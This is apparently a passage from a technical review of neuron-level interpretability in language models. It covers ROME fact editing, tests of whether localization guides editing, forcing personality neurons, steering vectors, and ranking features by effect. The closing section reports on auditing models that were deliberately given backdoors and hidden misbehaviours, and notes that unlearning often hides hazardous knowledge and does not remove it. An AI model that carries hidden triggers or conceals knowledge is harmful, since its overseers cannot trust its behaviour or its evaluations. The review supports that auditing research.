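In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Anyone who wants to account for a whole prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model.

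The low figure for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. If its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, it needs only 12%.

The router may make some neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but this held only for the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed.

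These counts are probably higher than necessary, because both studies kept the neurons with the strongest activations. Activation strength is an imperfect measure of a neuron's effect, so a different selection might preserve the predictions with fewer neurons. The limit of a 2.9% rise in loss also becomes stricter as models improve, since it allows a rise of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This may explain part of the increase in neuron count with model size.

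Average loss can also hide damage to rare concepts, just as overall accuracy hid the effect of removing a classifier's bed unit.

### Does one neuron control one concept?

A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict a token but use only a few of them for a particular concept. It is also possible that every neuron involved in a concept could be easy to interpret while none controls the concept alone. For example, if 50 neurons each add 0.1 to the margin in favour of "Paris", and each has a clear description connected with France, ablating one lowers the margin only from 5.0 to 4.9.

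Facts in real models seem to be closer to this case. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore see how the model reaches its answer without finding a single neuron that switches the answer off. Other results also involve groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 to control verb agreement, and Cammarata's demonstration with the riddle about *The Lion King* removed 18.

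Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron comes closer to a dedicated switch, because ablating it mainly harmed French. But the largest model could evidently predict French almost as well without it. "Responds to French" may be a correct description in both the small and the large model, but it doesn't tell us how much ablation harms French prediction in each.

Learned features don't always match concepts one to one either. The Arabic feature is inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a second feature is active instead. Several other features also respond to Arabic or related scripts. Ablating the main feature leaves the others in place, so an experimenter who wants to remove Arabic from the model's output still has to find a set of features.

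## Does finding a neuron give control of the concept?

An ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a unit. Controlling the behaviour through that unit also requires changes that work across different wordings and contexts and leave other behaviour alone. Some of the earlier results meet only part of this standard. The door units in the church generator produced doors, but only on buildings. Forcing a language's neurons on made LLaMA-2 answer in that language, but the same approach did little to improve other models' performance on tasks in the target language.

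### Locating and rewriting a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues, including David Bau of GAN Dissection, located facts in a language model and then tried to rewrite them there. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens and patched in activations from the clean run. They call this method causal tracing, and it is the version of activation patching that Zhang and Nanda later examined.

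Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

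To rewrite a fact, they edited a weight matrix instead of a neuron. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), uses the formula that removed watermarks from generated churches:

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k*.

Here k* is the vector of activations of all the neurons in one MLP block at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 texts that end with the subject. The matrix W₀ turns these activations into the block's output, and its columns are the neurons' write vectors. The edit adds d_j Λ to the write vector of each neuron j, so every write vector can change, but only along the direction Λ.

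Gradient descent finds the output v* that the block should produce for this subject. It looks for a vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", without much changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The requirement that k* should now produce exactly v* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (d · k*)

The matrix C, here estimated from Wikipedia text, helps keep the edit from spreading to other subjects. Suppose a block has two neurons. Neuron A has an activation of 5 for every subject. Neuron B has an activation of 3 for one subject in nine, including the Space Needle, and 0 for the rest. For the Space Needle, k* is (5, 3). If d were equal to k*, a subject with activations of (5, 0) would receive 25/34, or 74%, of the change. With C, d becomes (0, 3), and that subject receives none of the change. Any other subject with activations of (5, 3) still receives all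 of it, so an edit is most likely to spread to similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues therefore tested similar subjects as well as paraphrases. They inserted 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The first two columns of numbers show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects.

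| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The third method adds a multiple of the new answer's embedding to the weights of a fact's knowledge neurons. It did little better than no edit. This is evidence that a few neurons chosen by attribution are a poor place to change a fact. However, Dai and colleagues developed the method for BERT, and ROME also has the advantage of optimising the vector it writes.

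ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a more cautious form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, which the automatic measures had not detected.

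### Where editing works best

Edits to the middle layers generalised best, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that tracing had found the right place. But they compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location determined where to edit, editing layer 6 should have worked better for facts that tracing placed there. Hase and colleagues measured success as a fraction of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

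rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

In layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

These figures alone might exaggerate the result. Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer they tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures in the last layer, and little was left for the tracing results to explain. But they reached the same conclusion when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, when they tried other editing methods, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

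They also changed the goal of the edit, for example to erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these goals and methods, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. This left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

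An edit can change a model's answer at a different layer from the one that originally supplied it. Suppose a model scores "Seattle" higher than "Paris" by a margin of 3, and all of that margin comes from layer 15. Tracing looks for the layer that supplies the original answer, so it correctly locates the fact in layer 15. But an edit to layer 6 that adds 5 in favour of "Paris" changes the margin to −2, even if layer 15 still adds its 3 for "Seattle". The edit only needs a layer that can write a strong enough new answer in a form that later layers pass on.

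Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of override as a possible explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they point out that later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a new fact enters the residual stream.

Shone and Dunlap have since found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. This makes the explanation more plausible, because if a vector that promotes "Paris" in layer 15 does much the same in layer 6, an edit in either layer could work.

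Override also fits the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that the middle blocks are interchangeable. The results of Hase and colleagues are stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer for a particular fact than against the idea that middle MLP blocks recall facts. They also weaken a common argument, in which researchers locate a behaviour, change it by intervening there, and treat the success as proof of the location. If an edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success in one place is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

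Hase and colleagues studied whole layers in models of up to 6 billion parameters, using short factual prompts. Other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Researchers can now use ROME without locating anything first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, skips tracing and applies ROME to the layer that a software library sets by default.

### Forcing personality neurons high and low

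*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) set neurons to chosen values and measured the effect inside the model and on the word it produced. The study used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Llama 3 8B read each of the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire and had to name the trait the statement described. The experiment tests how the model classifies statements about personality, not whether the model can become more extraverted.

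For each trait, they ranked the statements by a neuron's value before its nonlinear function. A neuron scored highly if the statements about that trait came first. To change the answer from one trait to another, they set the new trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait, and the old trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their values on statements about other traits. Both settings are within the range of values the questionnaire produces, but near its ends.

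The sets of neurons were very large. Harada and Hamada took the top 30% for each trait, about 4,300 neurons in a single layer or 138,000 in the whole model.

They first forced neurons in layer 16 up or down and used a probe to read the trait from the residual stream. For some traits, the probe's prediction switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases, and it rarely switched to a third trait. Most of this effect came from raising the new trait's neurons. Lowering the old trait's neurons alone mostly spread the probe's predictions among the remaining traits.

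The word the model produced was much harder to control. Forcing neurons in layer 16 alone almost never produced the intended word. Forcing neurons throughout the model produced it in up to about half of cases, depending on the trait. Extraversion was the easiest to produce. Attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, and the effects for conscientiousness and open-mindedness were small.

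Arithmetic explains part of this gap. A linear probe gives each trait a score by multiplying the residual stream by a fixed vector p. Changing neuron j's activation by Δa_j changes the score by

Δa_j (p · w_j),

and the changes from all the neurons add up. If 4,300 neurons each add only 0.01, the score rises by 43. A probe that reads the stream directly after the edit gives the later layers no chance to respond, whereas the generated word depends on all of them. Those layers may ignore the change or counteract it, as the later layers of the church generator did when an experimenter tried to put a door in the sky.

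Harada and Hamada suggest that interventions may produce extraversion by accident because its neurons overlap more with those of other traits. But all the overlaps were well below chance, so overlap may not fully explain this. Forcing random sets of neurons of the same size would help show how much of the effect comes from disturbing so many neurons at once. Even if the selected neurons did much better than random ones, a set that includes nearly a third of the model's neurons would be a crude control for one concept.

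### How hard to push

A milder approach is to add a single vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream. Researchers usually obtain one by training it or by comparing activations on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap instead used the write vectors of existing neurons, which need no further training or labels. They chose the neurons using the passages that most activated each one, written descriptions of each neuron, and J-lens readings of what each adds to the output. The write vectors steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

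This is good evidence that a neuron's write vector can produce a concept. It is weaker evidence about the neuron's ordinary role, because an experimenter can add the vector at any strength and in places where the neuron would be inactive. Suppose a neuron's write vector has a length of 1, its highest activation on ordinary text is 6, and the residual stream has a length of 20. Scaling the write vector to a length of 20 and adding it to the stream has the same direct effect as an activation of 20. That is more than three times the neuron's highest activation on ordinary text, so the model may do something that the neuron never makes it do.

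A stronger push may also produce a different effect rather than more of the same one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. At one strength, for example, it makes the model write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards their own tasks when used separately but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

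Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that such vectors exist but not that they are common. Neurons' write vectors come from ordinary training, and many of them may behave more simply. Hewitt's reply to this kind of objection is that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" direction, and that vectors from other methods are not obviously more natural. Experiments on neurons should therefore test several strengths, including those the neuron reaches on ordinary text, and should test neurons together if the claim is about a set.

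Strong steering can also damage a model in ways that some tests miss. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, found that multiple-choice benchmarks can overlook the harm that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice question may only require the model to rank a few letters correctly once, while a written answer takes hundreds of tokens, and each mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from. The volunteers who noticed ROME's loss of fluency also did so by reading what the model wrote.

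### Predicting which unit will change the answer

An experimenter who wants to change a particular answer usually starts with several candidates that all look relevant. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed that the usual descriptions help little in choosing between them. They studied learned features rather than neurons, and for each feature they had the passages that activated it most and the tokens it directly promoted.

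One prompt asked for the colour of grass. Two features in similar layers were active on it, responded to text about green, and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features. The first led to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second led to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. When the question was about green's hex value, suppressing the second feature did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue. Both features control something about green, and the prompt determines which one affects the answer.

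Goel and colleagues then put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to have this effect, and scored where it put the right one:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5.

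| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the passages, the ranking was barely better than chance. The connections helped, but even with all the information, the right feature in a group of five would come between second and third place on average. Goel and colleagues chose groups whose members looked alike, so an ordinary list of candidates may be easier to rank. Ten groups is also a small sample. The researchers expect the method to work for any component that writes a vector to the residual stream. If so, an experimenter could use it to shorten a list of neurons before intervening on them.

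### Detection, auditing and unlearning

A neuron can be useful without controlling anything. One that responds to harmful text can help detect it even if ablating the neuron doesn't change what the model writes. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore seem most useful for detection when nobody has labelled examples yet.

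Another use is to find out what further training has done to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger appears. Others had learned to misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

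The comparison helped identify the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and neurons helped an auditor discover what the behaviour was. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This would explain why the method works, because a neuron's description from the original model would still be informative after finetuning.

They also looked at unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore score lower on questions about a subject while still containing the knowledge needed to answer them. Similarly, if switching off a set of neurons (ablation) stops a model from giving an answer, the information behind that answer may still be elsewhere in the network.
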